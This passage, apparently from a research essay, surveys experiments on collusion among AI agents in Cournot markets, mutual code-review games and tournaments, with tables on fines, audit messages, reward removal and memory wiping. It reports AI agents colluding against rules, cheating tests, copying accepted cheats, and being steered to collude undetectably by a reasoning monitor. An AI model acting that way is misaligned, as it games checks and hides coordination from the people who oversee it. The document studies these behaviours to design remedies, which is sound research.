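Many agents in Vaid's experiments broke the rule, though all of them had read it. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether a ban works better when backed by fines. They used a Cournot market with two firms and two goods, where firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises.

The firms can collude by dividing the market between them. Suppose each good sells for 100 minus half the total output, and each firm can make one good for 40 a unit and the other for 50. These are figures from the earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues that this one replicates. If the firms compete, each makes both goods and earns about 1,444 a round. If each makes only the good that it produces more cheaply, it can sell 60 units at a price of 70 and earn

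60 × (70 − 40) = 1,800.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran 90 markets under each of three regimes, using three language models separately and in mixed pairs. They rated collusion from 0 to 4 by how far the firms had specialised and how concentrated each market had become, compared with ordinary competition.

| Regime | Average rating | Markets with severe collusion (a rating of 4) |
|---|---|---|
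| No rules | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Monitoring, warnings and fines | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The ban had little effect overall. It reduced collusion by Grok-4 Fast agents, but pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with the ban than without it. Fines reduced collusion in all six combinations of models.

After a warning, a firm could be fined 35% of its profit for a round, then 75% and 100% for repeat offences. In the example, the lowest fine would take 630 from a firm earning 1,800, while dividing the market had gained it only 356. Under the usual deterrence condition, the expected fine must at least match the gain from colluding, so the organiser would have to fine at least 57% of collusive rounds at the lowest rate, or 20% at the highest.

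But the firms had to learn this from experience. The monitor acted in 81 of the 90 markets and issued 427 fines, so it mostly corrected collusion that had already begun. Firms also received notices every round about what the monitor was watching and whether they were under suspicion, and the experiment can't separate the effect of these notices from that of the fines.

Another weakness is that the monitor punished high concentration and specialisation, the same measures the researchers used to rate collusion. Firms might have colluded in a way that neither measure detects. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could learn to game fixed thresholds.

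Penalties during training can also reduce collusion. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes an experiment by Chica and colleagues in which Q-learning agents set prices for competing platforms. The researchers subtracted a penalty from what an agent learned whenever its price was above the market average. Collusion fell sharply as the penalty grew and approached zero for large penalties.

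### Does it help to tell agents that they were caught?

Cahyono compared penalties with and without an explanation, using a game in which two agents check each other's work. Each agent tests a piece of code, decides whether it has a bug, and then judges whether the other agent reached the right conclusion. The rules allow an agent to accept the other's work only after reading the complete test log. But messages can have at most 200 characters and the logs have at least 2,000, so an agent that follows the rules must always reject.

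In a game designed by Shi and colleagues, an agent earns 10 points if its own verdict is right and another 10 if its partner's verdict on its work is right. Since most of the work is sound, agents earn more by breaking the rule. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive if both agents accept each other's work. Shi and colleagues saw this in 94% of runs across ten models.

Cahyono ran 15 pairs of agents for each of three models. Each pair played until each agent had accepted the other's work twice. Cahyono then saved the history and continued it under several conditions. In one condition, an agent lost 10 points every time it accepted work without a complete log. The table below shows how this penalty changes the rewards when both agents have done their work correctly.

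| | Each earns without the penalty | Each earns with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 20 | 10 |
| Both reject | 0 | 0 |

The pair still gains 20 points in total by colluding. An agent gains nothing by stopping on its own, because it gets the same number of points whether it accepts or rejects. A penalty would have to exceed 20 points for the pair to do better by rejecting honestly, so it is not surprising that the penalty alone achieved little.

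| Share of later episodes with collusion | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Penalty without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |

The audit message named the violation but didn't change the rewards, so GPT-6 Luna must have been responding to the words. The other two models changed much less, and Gemini's decrease could easily be due to chance. Agents also read that somebody had caught them, which is a stronger signal than a general notice that somebody might be watching.

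Exposing collusion to the other agents can also work. In one test for *Colosseum*, two agents had instructions to maximise their joint reward through a private channel. A language model monitor read the channel and used the team's public board to report any secret coordination. The pair's average advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42, though the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 6.1. The monitor was told to flag any private agreement about who would do which task, whether or not it hurt anyone, so it would probably also expose harmless planning.

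Catching a cheat doesn't necessarily stop others from copying it. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. In another, a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised its author reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

Warnings from honest teammates worked better, but only if they came before the record labelled a cheat as accepted. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when there was no such label, compared with 82% when there was. A second warning also helped. In teams with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Organisers should therefore be slow to confirm a suspicious result, because a later correction may not fully undo the cheating that their approval encourages.

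A monitor that reads agents' reasoning may also miss that they have been steered to collude. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports that DeepSeek-R1 agents could be steered towards either extreme collusion or strong competition in ways that another language model couldn't detect from their written reasoning. The paper therefore argues for certifying agents by how they behave in test markets.

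### Collusion that outlives its reward

Cahyono mainly asked whether collusion stops when the reward does. Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward was needed to start collusion. But removing the reward later had surprisingly little effect.

| Share of later episodes with collusion | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
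| Reward stops and the agents know | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without the reward, replacing one of the two colluding agents ended their collusion, because the new agent always rejected unverified work. But the remaining agent still accepted such work in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts for the three models.

Collusion came back while the reward was still in place. The next table shows how often the new pair accepted each other's work twice within five episodes.

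| Model | One agent replaced | Both agents replaced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 15 of 30 runs | 2 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 13 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

For GPT-6 Luna and Gemini, collusion returned much more often when one experienced colluder stayed than when both agents were new. Even when the new partner was a different model, collusion returned in 69 of 90 runs. Collusion between Q-learning agents, by contrast, tends to break down when they meet a new rival, because each has adapted to the particular rival it trained with. The language models had instead learned to accept a summary as good enough evidence, which they could do with any partner.

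Wiping both agents' entire memory stopped the collusion every time, but deleting only part of it usually didn't. Cahyono separately removed the agents' past messages, their private reflections and the reasons recorded with each verdict. Collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and deleted material; the exception was GPT-6 Luna without its past messages. In a small follow-up with the same model, agents that could remember only their last five episodes gradually stopped colluding as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory.

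The remaining remedy was to repair the task, so Cahyono told the agents that they could now send complete logs, and made one agent's work faulty. Agents that had been colluding accepted the faulty work in none of 45 cases for two of the models and in 2 of 45 for the third, almost the same as agents with no memory. They didn't need to lose their memory to stop colluding, because they could now follow the rule and still earn the reward.

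The task in Vaid's experiments had the same flaw, since no honest program could pass every test. Adding a note that the test was faulty helped there too, reducing copying from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1 but only from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Before increasing penalties, an organiser should check that an honest entrant can succeed.

These persistence rates may not generalize. Cahyono continued only those pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes, and slower pairs might give it up more easily. Persistence also depends on the task. When GPT-6 Luna searched databases instead of checking code, telling it that the reward had stopped cut collusion to 1 of 25 episodes.

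The collusion was also mild, and did not amount to a general willingness to help each other cheat. The agents had learned to ignore one rule that they couldn't follow, and most of the work they accepted was correct. In another test, with GPT-6 Luna, colluders never lied to an auditor to protect their partner, and when the partner had warned them that work might be wrong, they accepted wrong work only 2 times out of 27.

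### Why good incentives may not be enough

Entrants may not compete honestly even when the format makes honest competition the best response for every coalition. The theorems about tournaments show which strategy earns the highest reward, but they predict what entrants will do only if entrants follow the current rewards. Cahyono's agents often kept doing what had been rewarded in the past.

Habit matters most when a format removes the gain from colluding without penalizing collusion. Once the reward had stopped, the agents earned nothing whether they accepted or rejected. Similarly, under win-share scoring, a pair that fixes the match between its members leaves their combined score unchanged. If they already habitually trade wins and care only about that total, the scoring gives them no reason to stop. For the same reason, a zero-sum score may fail to restore competition between two players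 that have learned to cooperate.

An individual player still loses reward by throwing a match, so training can weaken the habit as long as the model sometimes plays to win. The model's weights don't change during an evaluation, so a new scoring rule can affect only how the model uses the knowledge and habits it already has.

None of the tests made collusion clearly unprofitable for the pair, so Cahyono's results don't show that incentives are useless. Nobody knows how long the habit would have lasted under a larger penalty. The fines in the Cournot market reduced collusion a lot, although they didn't eliminate it.

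If agents keep notes or past conversations, an organiser can erase all of these when introducing a new scoring rule. This won't remove a habit that training has built into a model's weights. To remove that, the developer would have to retrain the model or go back to a version saved before the habit appeared, which requires knowing roughly when it appeared.

### Remedies that still need testing

Competition authorities often break up cartels by pardoning the first member to confess. In the European truck cartel, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by confessing first. Idowu and colleagues suggest offering AI agents the same leniency, but experiments on this seem to be lacking.

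Sparing an agent the penalty if it reports its partner would probably work better on rivals than on copies of the same agent. Suppose two colluding agents have a probability p of being caught, and each would lose S if they were. If one reports the other, it loses nothing and its partner loses S. A selfish agent is better off reporting, because it expects to lose pS by staying silent. Two copies that care only about their total would lose S if one reported and an average of 2pS if both stayed silent, so they would report only if p were above 1/2. Any further profit from colluding would raise that threshold.

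Idowu and colleagues also propose adding whistleblower agents, which are rewarded for exposing collusion, and permanently banning repeat offenders. A ban is hard to enforce because a developer can change a model slightly and enter it again under another name. Vaid suggests a simpler experiment, in which the organiser deletes rejected cheats from the shared record, instead of leaving them there with a label, to see whether cheating stops spreading.
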